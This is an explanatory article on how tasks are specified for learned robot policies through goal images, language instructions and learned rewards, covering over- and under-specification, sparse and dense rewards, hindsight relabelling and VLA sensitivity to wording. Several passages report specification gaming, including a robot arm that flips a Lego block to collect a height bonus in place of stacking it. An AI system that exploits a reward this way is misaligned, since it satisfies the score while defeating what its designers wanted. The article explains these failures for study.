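# Specifying tasks for learned robot policies with goal images, language and learned rewards

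## What it means to specify a task for a learned robot policy

A robot policy is a function that maps a robot's observations to its next action. A learned policy gets its behaviour from data (recorded demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, or both) instead of hand-written rules, and is usually a neural network. Many current policies can do many tasks, so someone has to tell the robot which one to do. A task specification is whatever people use to tell the robot this, or to judge afterwards whether it did the task. It can be a photograph of the finished scene, a sentence, a demonstration, or a rule for scoring behaviour. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on a pretrained model of images and text, mostly take a sentence.

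Each format leaves out part of what the person had in mind, and some add requirements the person never had. These mismatches can lead to two failures studied in AI alignment research. In reward misspecification, the robot optimises a score that ranks behaviours differently than its designers would. In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal was correct, but the policy still competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

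Suppose a desk has a left and a right drawer, both partly open. A blue mug, a white mug and a stapler are on top. A robot arm is bolted to one side, and a camera points down from above.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is the complete situation at one moment, including how far out each drawer is, where the mugs and the stapler are, and the angle of every joint in the arm. The robot rarely has access to the full state. It has an observation, typically a camera image, and an image from above does not show the inside of a shut drawer. Many papers call the image itself the state, which is a problem only when something important is out of view. An action is one motor command, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The policy picks an action, the state changes, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state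 to a stopping point.

A reward function gives a number to states or to whole executions. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, write it as R(s₀, s), which equals 1 if going from the starting state s₀ to the state s completes the task, and 0 if it does not. The starting state has to be in there because of requests like "move the stapler to the right", which no single end state defines. The robot's objective over an episode of T steps is then to maximise the expected sum of rewards:

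E[ R(s₀, s₀) + R(s₀, s₁) + … + R(s₀, s_T) ]

The expectation, E, is an average over everything that chance affects, such as whether the gripper slips. Suppose the task is to shut the left drawer and T is 100. A policy that shuts it at step 80 and leaves it shut collects 21 points, one for each state from step 80 to step 100. If it does this in only half of its attempts, its expected sum is 10.5. A policy that always shuts the drawer at step 40 and leaves it shut collects 61, so this objective favours both reliability and speed.

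Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards. A robot can also use a reward to plan, by predicting where several action sequences would lead and carrying out the one with the best predicted score. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, so it needs no reward.

### The specification as input and as judge

A specification can be an input that the policy receives together with the camera image, or it can be used to score what the robot did. Researchers call the first use conditioning the policy on the specification.

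*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) illustrates the input role with the task of closing a cabinet. The policy can receive either the sentence "close the cabinet door" or a picture of the closed door, along with the robot's state. To train such a policy by imitation, engineers pair every recorded episode with a specification that fits it. This is easy with pictures, since the last frame of a successful recording already shows the finished task. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to turn the final frames of about 80,000 demonstrations into line drawings, so that a person could later direct the robot with a hand-drawn sketch. They chose imitation partly because they saw no easy way to write a reward that measures how well a real scene matches a sketch, and the sketches worked as inputs without one.

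*LangForce* (2026) tests how much the instruction matters by comparing a VLA with a version that receives camera images but no instruction, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Where several tasks share one scene, the version without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, against 97.4% for the full model. The desk is such a scene, because the camera image doesn't show which drawer the person wants shut. On the three parts of the benchmark where each scene has only one task, the version without instructions still succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts, so a high score on those parts is weak evidence that a policy uses its instruction.

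A goal image can also be used fairly directly to compute a reward. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) points out that goal images are easy to ground because, as images, they can be compared with other states. Software can measure how close the current camera view is to the goal image, either pixel by pixel or in a learned representation, and use that closeness as the reward. A sentence can't be compared with a camera view this directly, so computing a reward from it requires a way to connect words to pixels. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Some methods use a pretrained model to compute how similar an image is to the sentence. Another asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. An instruction such as "Shut the left drawer"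 can therefore be an input to the policy, a scoring model, or both.

The task description given to a robot can differ from the criteria used to score it. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, proposed a standard test in which the robot receives a picture or a sentence, while the experimenter scores the result with predicates that the robot is never given. Predicates are checkable statements such as "the plate is on the table". This works well in a simulator, because software can read every object's position. They concede that it may be infeasible on real hardware, and there a person or a learned reward model has to judge the result.

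### Over-specification and under-specification

Sets let us state exactly how a specification goes wrong. For a given starting state, let A be the set of outcomes the person would accept and B the set of outcomes that satisfy the specification. For now, an outcome is just an end state, regardless of how the robot reached it.

- Over-specification: some outcome is in A but not in B. The specification rejects a result that the person would have been happy with.
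- Under-specification: some outcome is in B but not in A. The specification accepts a result that the person would have rejected.

The specification fully determines the task when A and B are the same set. A single specification can meet both definitions because they concern different outcomes.

Suppose a person wants the white mug in the left drawer and both drawers shut, and does not care where the other things on the desk end up. They give the robot a photograph, taken from above, of the desk the last time everything was put away. It shows the blue mug in the back corner and the stapler at a slight angle beside it. The photograph over-specifies the task because an outcome with the stapler five centimetres further over would not match it, even though the person would be satisfied. It also under-specifies the task because the camera cannot see into a shut drawer, so the photograph would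 still match if the white mug were in the right drawer.

A goal image can specify too much about a task or too little. Nair and colleagues note that a goal image for pushing one object also fixes the positions of the other objects and the robot. Batra and colleagues warn that a goal image does not specify where unseen objects should go and may be unable to show that one object belongs inside another.

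Sentences can also be both too loose and too strict. "Put the white mug in the left drawer and shut both drawers" allows the arm to sweep the stapler onto the floor. If the person named the left drawer out of habit and would have been just as happy with the right one, the sentence also rules out outcomes they would have accepted. Sundaresan and colleagues share the common view that language is ambiguous and images over-specify, which seems right as a description of tendencies. Their example is a request to put the utensils, napkin and plate on the table, which does not specify where the fork goes relative to the plate. A user can remove the ambiguity by dictating distances in centimetres, but few people would want to give instructions that way.

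When a specification acts as a judge, B is the set of outcomes that get the passing score. When it acts as an input, B has to mean the outcomes that fit the specification on an ordinary reading, and the policy's training determines what actually happens. A policy given a vague input may not choose sensibly among the outcomes that input permits. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with vague prompts. When told "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random without heading for the apple. This is one task in one set of tests, but it shows that an under-specified instruction can leave a policy doing nothing useful, as well as lead it to do the wrong task.

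### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost all the time. If the robot gets a point only once the left drawer is fully shut, and an untrained arm's random movements never shut it, every attempt scores zero and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. A dense reward changes with partial progress, for instance with each centimetre the drawer closes.

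*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) tested two reinforcement learning algorithms on manipulation tasks for a robot hand. When the reward came only from completing the task, learning from scratch mostly failed, except on one task that involved manipulating an object within the hand's grasp. Adding hand-designed hints to the reward (reward shaping) enabled one algorithm to learn, but the other still did poorly. The resulting policies often produced unnatural-looking movements.

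A sparse reward can still describe a task well, because sparsity concerns how often the robot gets informative feedback, whereas over- and under-specification concern which outcomes the feedback favours. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one kind of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds the change in Φ to the reward at each transition. On the desk, Φ could be how far in the left drawer is. Pushing the drawer in then earns a bonus, and pulling it out again loses the same amount. This makes the reward denser without changing the task it describes. The paper also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from a positive linear transformation, may alter the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

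According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms that can alter the best policy.

The table gives one reward for each combination. It assumes that the person wants the left drawer shut and cares about nothing else on the desk.

| | Pins down the intended task | Does not pin it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | 1 when the left drawer is fully shut, otherwise 0 | 1 when either drawer is fully shut, otherwise 0 |
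| **Dense** | The same point for a shut left drawer, plus a potential-based bonus as the drawer moves in | A score at every step for how close the gripper is to the left handle |

With the reward in the bottom right cell, an arm that hovers at the handle of an open drawer scores as well as one that shuts it. DeepMind (2020) described a similar problem in a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for getting the red block's bottom face high up. The arm flipped the red block over. According to a reply in the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, the arm got a fixed bonus once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up and earned nothing more for extra height. The bonus was meant to make learning easier, but the arm learned from it to flip the block instead of stacking it.

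Sparsity and over-specification do often occur together, since a picture that fixes every object's position is one that few states match.

### Many instructions, many tasks

Language adds another complication because sentences and tasks do not correspond one to one. In an example from Nair and colleagues, "pick up the marker" can describe picking up either the blue marker or the green one, while "pick up the blue marker" and "grasp and lift the blue marker" describe the same task. On the desk, "pick up the mug" fits two tasks, each of which can be phrased in many other ways.

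Ideally a policy would succeed equally often under every phrasing of the same task, but current ones can fall far short of this. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, measured how often π0.5 turned on a simulated stove under different wordings. "Switch on the stove" worked 100% of the time and "switch on the hot plate" 2%. With 50 attempts per phrase, a gap that large is not noise. Some of the smaller gaps they list may be, because they tested 426 pairs of phrases on this model without correcting for the number of comparisons. *CoBoVLA* (2026) collects results for a range of models on a benchmark of paraphrased instructions. Models with 97–99% success on the standard wording fall to between 46% and 76%. Its own, much smaller model dropped only from 91.4% to 81.1%, so such large losses are not inevitable.

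People do not keep to standard wording when they give instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The 750 replies averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one manipulation and only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. Participants kept instructions short by grouping manipulations together, and the fraction of required manipulations that they described separately fell from 1.00 to 0.21.

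Xu and Wu then tested π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks, using instructions that a language model had written to vary one feature at a time. The policy succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Success fell to 33.5% when the instruction described the desired result ("The banana should be in the bowl"), and to 22.8% when it stated only an intention ("I want to clear the table"). Part of the last drop may come from the scoring. The test scores every phrasing against the same physical task, so a robot that cleared the table by putting the banana somewhere else would presumably be marked as a failure, even though it had done what the instruction asked.

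## Goal images: how a picture becomes a training signal and what it fixes by accident

A goal image needs no wording because it has the same format as the robot's own observations. Any frame the camera records can serve as a goal in training, since it shows a scene the robot actually reached. Nobody has to describe the frame, so nobody specifies which parts of it matter, and this causes most of the problems with goal images.

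### Learning to reach goals

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy to reach many goals. The policy takes a goal as input, and the reward is 1 in states that satisfy the goal and 0 in all others. Each episode can have a different goal.

This reward is sparse, and it gets sparser as the goal includes more conditions. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) showed the problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a toy example. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained policy will practically never hit the right one. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits. They argue that encouraging it to explore would not help, because there are too many states to visit.

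Their solution relies on the fact that a failed attempt at one goal is a successful attempt at another. On the desk it would go like this:

1. The policy gets the goal "blue mug in the back left corner". It pushes the mug to the middle of the desk and earns nothing.
2. The training program stores every step of the episode: the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
3. The program stores the same steps again under a different goal, "blue mug in the middle of the desk", and recomputes the rewards. The end of the episode now earns a 1.
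4. The learning algorithm trains on both copies.

Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the policy picks, but not what those actions do to the mug. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that the policy chose while pursuing something else. (Andrychowicz and colleagues actually give −1 for every step short of the goal and 0 at the goal. Over episodes of equal length, this ranks policies in the same order.)

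With relabelling, the algorithm handled 50 bits. The same paper then tested a simulated arm on three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slid to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm solved none of them until relabelling was added, and then it solved all three almost perfectly. The best version gave each step four or eight substitute goals taken from later in the same episode. With a dense reward, based on the distance between the object and its target, the arm failed all three tasks with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

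That was in 2017, and newer methods still build on the idea. *GCHR* (2025) starts with the same relabelling step, taking substitute goals from states the robot reached later in the episode. Relabelling can't make up for poor exploration, though. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance. For example, an arm that has never touched the drawer can have thousands of relabelled successes, none of which involves the drawer.

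### Using camera frames as goals

To relabel an episode, the program needs a way to turn any state into a goal that the state satisfies. In the 2017 experiments, the simulator provided the object's position, which served as the goal, with a tolerance of a few centimetres. The experimenters left the gripper's position out of the goal because they had decided it didn't matter.

With camera images, nobody has to make that decision, because the last frame of the episode becomes the new goal. Large collections of robot recordings can therefore be used as they are. *CAPE* (2026), for example, uses recordings with no rewards or task labels to train a system that plans towards goal images. To use the same recordings with language, a person or a model would have to write the task descriptions.

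But the frame includes the arm, the stapler and everything else in view. If the arm moves above the desk and touches nothing, the relabelled episode counts as a perfect example of reaching that arm pose while leaving everything else as it was. Many episodes early in training are likely to be like this, so the policy gets a lot of practice at reproducing arm poses and very little at moving mugs.

Goal images come without extra work during training, but afterwards a person who wants to give the robot a new task has to supply a picture of the result. If the task is to tidy a desk, the person may have to tidy it first to take the picture. Zhang and colleagues note that visual goals usually need curated pictures and are sensitive to changes in viewpoint, object appearance and layout.

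### What a full match costs

Suppose five things in the picture can vary (the target mug, three other objects and the arm), and each has ten possible places. Random behaviour leaves each in any of its places with equal probability, independently of the others. The person cares only about the mug.

P(mug in place) = 1/10

P(all five in place) = (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

On average, the robot therefore gets its first reward after 10 attempts if the test checks only the mug, and after 100,000 if it checks the whole picture. At 30 seconds per attempt, the first case takes five minutes and the second about 35 days.

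Assuming independence exaggerates the problem, because objects the arm does not touch stay where they are. If the other three objects already match the picture and are not moved, only the mug and the arm still have to match it, and the chance of that is 1 in 100. But if the picture was taken last week and someone has used the desk since, the robot also has to restore the old arrangement, which random behaviour will hardly ever do.

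Noise and changing light mean that two photographs of the same scene from a real camera almost never match in every pixel, so a reward for an exact match would almost always be zero. The software instead has to measure how close the current view is to the goal image, and there are several ways to do this.

### Pixel distance and perceptual similarity

The simplest measure subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Its weakness is that large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the arm covers 600 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, the mug covers 40, and each pixel that shows the wrong thing adds 1 to the distance. An object in the wrong place produces two patches of wrong pixels, one where it should be and one where it is. If the patches do not overlap, the distances are as follows.

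| Outcome | Wrong pixels from the mug | Wrong pixels from the arm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved yet | 80 | 1,200 | 1,280 |
| Arm posed as in the picture, mug untouched | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Mug in place, arm somewhere else | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Both as in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arm that matches its pose in the goal image but ignores the mug removes 94% of the pixel distance, while one that moves the mug as the person wanted but then rests somewhere else removes 6%. In simulated tests by Nair and colleagues, a planner that minimised pixel distance tried to match the arm's pose and was about as successful as random behaviour.

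Pixel distance also gives no credit for moving the mug closer until it starts to overlap its place in the goal image. Before then, 80 pixels are wrong however near the mug is. For positioning the mug, this supposedly dense reward is almost as sparse as one that requires an exact match.

A change in lighting can also affect the distance more than the mug does. If every pixel gets brighter by 0.15, on the scale where a completely wrong pixel counts as 1, the distance goes up by 4,096 × 0.15², or about 92. The increase is roughly the same for every action, so it may not change which one looks best, but it could easily make a threshold for detecting task completion unreliable.

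Perceptual similarity compares a neural network's responses to the two images instead of comparing their pixels. The best-known version is LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). That paper collected people's judgements of which images look alike and found that the internal features of deep networks matched those judgements far better than the classic formulas did. The result held across different architectures and kinds of training.

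LPIPS did better than pixel distance in Nair and colleagues' tests, but two pictures can look alike even when the robot has not done its task. Two photographs of a cluttered desk that differ only in the position of one mug look nearly the same to most people. If the task were to move the mug, a measure that matched human judgements of similarity perfectly would therefore give a high score to a robot that had not touched it.

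### Distance in a learned representation

A third option is to train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector. The reward is then the negative squared distance between the latent vector z of the current view and the latent vector z_g of the goal image:

r = −‖z − z_g‖²

Whether this helps depends on what information the encoder keeps. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) examines encoders that learn by compressing and reconstructing whole images. These encoders have to represent the arm because it is in the image, so the reward still depends on where the arm is.

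Current planners use newer encoders but have a related problem. They rely on a world model, a network that predicts the next latent vector from the current one and an action. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one that ends closest to the goal image's latent vector. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) tested how precisely these vectors record physical positions. On a block-stacking task, the median error in recovering the position of the robot's hand was 3.2 cm, more than the 2 cm the test allowed.

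In the stacking trials, the robot succeeded 44.8% of the time when matching the goal image required moving only the hand, and 16.1% when it also required moving a block. In a second system, built on a pretrained image encoder, the figures were 61.2% and 5.7%. Some of the gap must arise because moving a block into place takes more skill than moving the hand.

Another experiment suggests that the representation also matters. When Hara and Suzuki trained the first system to record the hand's position more precisely, success rose by 5.9 percentage points on the hand-only trials and fell by 8.2 points on the trials with a block. Training on the block's position instead raised success by 6.8 points on the block trials and lowered it by 7.9 points on the hand-only trials. Training on both raised overall success from 30.1% to about 35%. They trained one model per condition and can't fully explain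 the pattern. The model trained on the block's position also recorded the hand's position more accurately than before, yet it got worse at reaching.

The scoring in these tests was also over-specified. A stacking trial counted as a success only if the robot's hand ended up within 2 cm of its position in the goal image, which would not matter to someone who just wanted the blocks stacked.

All the measures so far depend on how closely the current view resembles the goal image, which is a poor guide when the goal is many steps away. Suppose the white mug belongs in the left drawer, which is shut both now and in the goal image. The robot has to open the drawer first, which makes the scene look less like the goal image. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) tested planning directly towards a distant goal image on four tasks with a real arm. This approach succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared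 with 68.8% for their full system, which generates images of intermediate steps and starts its search from actions that a trained policy suggests.

### Learned time-to-goal

A better measure might be how long it would take to get from the current view to the goal. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder to estimate this from videos of people going about everyday activities, without robot data or descriptions of the videos.

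VIP treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame. Each frame before the last gets a reward of −1 and the last gets 0, much as in hindsight experience replay, so the sum of rewards from any frame onwards counts the frames that remain, with a discount on later ones. VIP trains the encoder so that the distance d(o, g) between an image o and a goal image g represents this count. Training pulls the first and last frames of a clip together while keeping the distance to the goal at each frame consistent with the distance at the next, allowing for the step between them. As a result, the frames of a clip tend to line up in order on the way to the goal. If people in the videos open drawers before putting things in them, an open drawer could end up closer to "mug in shut drawer" than a shut one.

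The robot's reward for each step is the decrease in distance:

R_t = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

This has the same form as the potential-based bonus for the desk drawer, with −d as the potential, so moving the arm away from the goal and back adds no net reward.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each filmed from three camera positions. A planner searched for the action sequence with the highest reward. When it searched more thoroughly, its success rate rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with the other representations. Those representations had assigned high rewards to scenes in which the robot had made no progress, and a more thorough search found such scenes more often.

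In reinforcement learning on the same tasks, VIP's reward led to success in 40% of cases and a sparse reward led to none, even when the policy had access to the true state. In the 2017 experiments, sparse rewards worked and simple dense ones did not, but the set-up was different. The policy practised many goals and could learn from relabelled failures, whereas in the VIP experiments it had one goal per task and no relabelling. The dense reward in 2017 was also just the distance between object and target, while VIP's was a learned estimate of the time remaining.

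VIP also helped on a real robot arm, with about 20 demonstrations per task. Ma and colleagues used its reward to give more weight to the moments in the demonstrations that made the most progress. The arm then folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for plain imitation with the same encoder.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), describes a remaining weakness of methods, including VIP, that measure the distance to a goal representation. An arm sometimes has to back away from an object to get a better grip on it, and the score may register this as lost progress.

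### What a picture leaves open

Even a perfect measure of closeness to the goal image could not supply information that the image lacks, such as what is inside a shut drawer. Batra and colleagues suggest showing the robot a sequence of images, from camera positions that someone has chosen to remove the ambiguity. A picture of the open drawer would show which drawer the white mug is in, but the robot would then also need to know that the drawer should end up shut. Some facts, such as whether the drawer has latched, are hard to photograph from any angle.

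A goal image also doesn't show how general the request is. Nair and colleagues give the example of grasping any marker from a desk with several on it. The image has to show one particular marker in the gripper, say a blue one. Taken literally, it over-specifies the task by ruling out the others. If the software loosens the match to accept other markers, it will also accept them when the person wanted only the blue one. The image is the same for both requests, so the robot cannot tell from it which one the person meant.

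Some tasks have no end state, such as moving to the right indefinitely, an example from Nair and colleagues. Any photograph of the arm shows it in one position, and once the arm gets there, a reward for matching the photograph is highest if it stays there. A goal image also can't specify how the robot should reach the end state, for example slowly.

### Repairs and what they cost

Several repairs make the software ignore parts of the picture. ROLL removes the robot's arm. Its users first record the robot moving at random with no objects around, and train a network to recognise the arm's pixels. The software then subtracts the arm and the fixed background from each image and compares only what is left. In simulation this made learning much faster. The method requires the extra recording, a background that does not change, and another network to estimate where an object is when the arm hides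 it. It also keeps every movable object in the comparison, so in the five-object illustration it would improve the odds only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Reaching 1 in 10 requires singling out the mug.

*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) trained a small classifier to pick out the objects of interest, so that the reward excluded everything else, including the robot. Marking those objects in the 20 training images took five minutes. Each new setting needs its own marked images.

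*Visual Foresight* (2018) has the user select a pixel on an object in the camera view and a place for it to go, instead of supplying a goal image. The planner then minimises the expected distance between the pixel and its target. Moving the mug halfway now counts as progress, which it did not under pixel distance to a goal image. The user has to make a selection for each object and can specify only movements visible in the image plane.

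A more recent approach marks the target afresh at every moment. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used a camera mounted near the gripper, together with an object detector that draws a box around the target in each frame. The policy receives this box as an extra layer of the image. The box can also serve as a dense reward, because it fills more of the view as the gripper approaches. If F is the fraction of the image inside the box, the reward is

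R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10F)) − 1

The formula magnifies small changes when the target is far away. A box that covers 5% of the view gives a reward of 0.24, and one that covers half gives 0.99.

In simulation, policies that received the box reached the target in 99.9% of trials, with both familiar and new objects. Policies that received a picture of the target learned poorly. That picture was a close-up of the object, not a photograph of a finished scene, so the comparison is better evidence about how to specify an object than about goal images in general.

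The box identifies an object but doesn't specify what to do with it. For a lifting task, Shahriar and colleagues had to add rewards for touching the object and raising it. The method also depends on the detector. A real arm trained with one detector learned within 60,000 steps to reach its targets. With another, which often detected the target where there was none, the arm pursued reward from the false detections and failed to reach the objects.

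Planners that compare latent vectors need a different fix, since a goal's latent vector covers the whole scene. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), which uses 3D scans instead of photographs, lets the user give target coordinates for the robot or an object. A network then generates a goal vector from those coordinates and the current scene, so the goal keeps everything else as it is now rather than as it was in an old picture. This seems a sensible default for most household requests, although the user has to supply coordinates.

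The remaining repairs use more than one example. Batra and colleagues define the task by a set of acceptable end states. They also suggest letting the robot explore both finished and unfinished scenes to work out which features matter. If the mug is in the same corner in every finished scene while the stapler moves around, the stapler's position probably doesn't matter.

A goal distribution specifies how much each object's position matters. It replaces each object's single target position with an average position μ and a spread σ, and the penalty for an object at position x is (x − μ)²/σ². If the spread is 1 cm for the mug and 30 cm for the stapler, a 5 cm error gives a penalty of 25 for the mug and about 0.03 for the stapler.

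This requires the user to arrange and photograph the finished scene many times, varying everything that doesn't matter. Forgetting to vary something can be worse than giving a single picture. If the stapler happens to stay in the same place in every photograph, its estimated spread might be 0.1 cm. Being 5 cm off would then add 2,500 points to the penalty, making the stapler's position the strictest requirement. No set of photographs, however varied, can specify "keep moving right", because each one shows a place to stop.

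## Language instructions: how words select behaviour and what they leave open

Words can express requests that no photograph can, such as "keep moving right". But the word "drawer" doesn't look like a drawer, so the robot needs a link between words and what it sees and does. Researchers call this link grounding, and learned policies get it from data.

### Language-conditioned imitation

Language-conditioned imitation starts from recorded episodes that each come with a sentence, such as "shut the left drawer". Training repeats three operations for every step of every episode:

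1. A text encoder, which is a network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the sentence l into a vector.
2. The policy takes this vector and the camera image o_t and gives a probability to each possible action.
3. The training program adjusts the policy so that the recorded action a_t becomes more probable.

Written as a loss to minimise, this is

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a_t | o_t, l)

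where π_θ is the policy, θ stands for its adjustable numbers, and the average runs over all recorded steps.

The policy has no built-in definition of "left" and has to learn the word from recordings. Suppose the arm shuts the left drawer in some recordings and the right one in others, from the same starting scene. The policy can't predict from the image which drawer the arm will shut, so it can reduce its loss only by using the word. If the arm shuts the left drawer in every recording, the word adds nothing to the image, and the policy doesn't need to learn it.

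The loss also determines how the policy responds to a vague instruction. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as the demonstrators did given the same instruction and scene. Suppose 100 recordings are labelled "pick up the mug", and the arm takes the blue mug in 80 of them and the white mug in 20. A policy that minimises the loss will go for the blue mug about 80% of the time, so someone who says "pick up the mug" and means the white one will get it in about one attempt in five.

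### Learning from play with few sentences

Someone has to write the sentences that describe a recording, whereas goal images come from the recording itself. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) present a method that needs very few written sentences.

The experiment used a simulated desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and one movable block. People operated the robot arm remotely for about seven hours without any assigned task, which researchers call play. Software cut the recording into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds, and the last frame of each became its goal image. Annotators then watched 10,000 of the windows, about 0.1%, and for each typed an instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. These are called hindsight labels, because people write them after the event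 and the training program treats them as the original instructions.

One policy learned from both goal images and sentences. An image encoder or a text encoder converted each goal into a vector of 32 numbers, and the policy received the goal only as that vector. The policy therefore learned to move the arm mostly from goal images, and the sentences were needed mainly to train the text encoder to produce useful vectors.

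On 18 tasks, the policy succeeded in 68.6% of attempts when given sentences. A policy trained and tested with goal images alone succeeded in 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On chains of four instructions, the two policies scored 52.1% and 53.0%, respectively. Ordinary imitation, with 100 labelled demonstrations of each task and no play, reached 20.0% on the 18 tasks. Training on only 1.5 hours of play, the same amount as the demonstrations, still gave 47.1%, so the advantage did not come only from having more data.

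Lynch and Sermanet also swapped their text encoder for one pretrained on text in many languages. Success rose to 74.1% on the 18 tasks, and from 37.6% to 60.2% on about 15,000 instructions with unfamiliar synonyms.

The near tie between sentences and goal images is good evidence that a few labels can be enough, but weaker evidence that sentences lose no information, because the test contained little ambiguity. With one block on the desk, "pick up the object" could refer only to that block. About 74% of the test instructions also appeared word for word in training, and the experiments all used a single simulated scene.

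### How current VLAs use the same recipe

Current VLAs train on the same kind of loss but start from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to add actions. Engineers can extend the model's vocabulary with tokens that stand for movements, so that it writes actions as it writes words, or they can attach a separate network, called an action expert, that refines random noise into a smooth movement. They then train the system on recorded robot episodes paired with sentences.

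Pretraining teaches the model to connect "mug" with pictures of mugs, but not to connect "put away" with the motors of a particular arm. It has to learn that from robot data, where the language is narrow. Wanna and colleagues audited several widely used collections and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in them were unique. RT-1, a collection of kitchen recordings with more than 3.7 million instructions, contains only 577 different sentences built from 49 words. Those words include "white", "left" and "drawer", but not "mug", "put" or "shut". Other collections have larger vocabularies, of up to about 1,200 words. The audit did not test how much the narrow language hurts performance.

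Robot training can also damage the model's existing grounding. An action expert usually starts with random weights. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that its early training signals corrupt the language model it is attached to. They get better results on unfamiliar instructions by first training the action expert on images and actions without text.

### What a sentence leaves open

Even a policy with perfect grounding would have to fill in details that the instruction leaves unspecified. In the desk setting, these details fall into five groups.

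| Left open | Instruction | A result that fits the words but not the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Pick up the mug" | The arm lifts the blue mug, and the person wanted the white one |
| Where exactly | "Put the stapler next to the mug" | The stapler ends up in front of the mug, where it is in the way |
| How | "Shut the drawer" | The arm slams the drawer, and a mug inside tips over |
| When to stop | "Open the drawer a bit" | The drawer opens 2 cm, too little to get a mug in |
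| What must stay unchanged | "Put the white mug in the drawer" | The arm knocks the stapler off the desk on the way |

A policy can use the scene to fill the first gap if the words point to something in it. Xu and Wu found that π0.5 lost 2.8 percentage points when an instruction identified things by description or position ("the bin on the left") instead of naming them directly. It lost 11.1 points when the instruction left out the objects and destinations altogether. People rely on the scene more as tasks get longer. In the instructions Xu and Wu collected, the share of actions, objects and destinations that participants stated directly fell from 0.89 for a single manipulation to 0.27 for three or more.

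The scene doesn't show how hard to push or what to leave alone, and the training commands rarely mention either. None of RT-1's 49 words describes speed or force. Across the collections in the audit, fewer than 1% of commands contain a negation, so a policy has very few examples from which to learn requests like "don't touch the stapler".

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) sorts ambiguity differently, grouping its 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear kitchen tasks by whether the ambiguity concerns human preferences, common sense or safety. These categories help in deciding how the robot should handle missing information. It may have to ask which mug someone likes, because only that person knows, but it shouldn't need to ask whether a metal bowl can go in the microwave.

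### When openness helps and when it harms

Leaving details open is an advantage when the person would accept every outcome that fits the words, because the robot can then produce whichever is easiest. It can also be harmless because of the robot's defaults. If every demonstrator shut drawers gently, an imitation policy will tend to do the same even when the instruction doesn't mention force. This is probably why short instructions work as often as they do. Problems arise when the default differs from what this person wants, as with the blue mug that demonstrators picked up 80% of the time. If the instruction is given to a learned reward instead of a policy, this mismatch affects how outcomes are scored.

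More detailed instructions are only a partial remedy. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* found that π0.5 also performed worse when the prompt was overly detailed. Xu and Wu found that even fully specified instructions worked better when given one step at a time than in a single prompt. For π0-FAST, a related VLA, this raised success from 8.2% to 19.5%.

### Robots that ask

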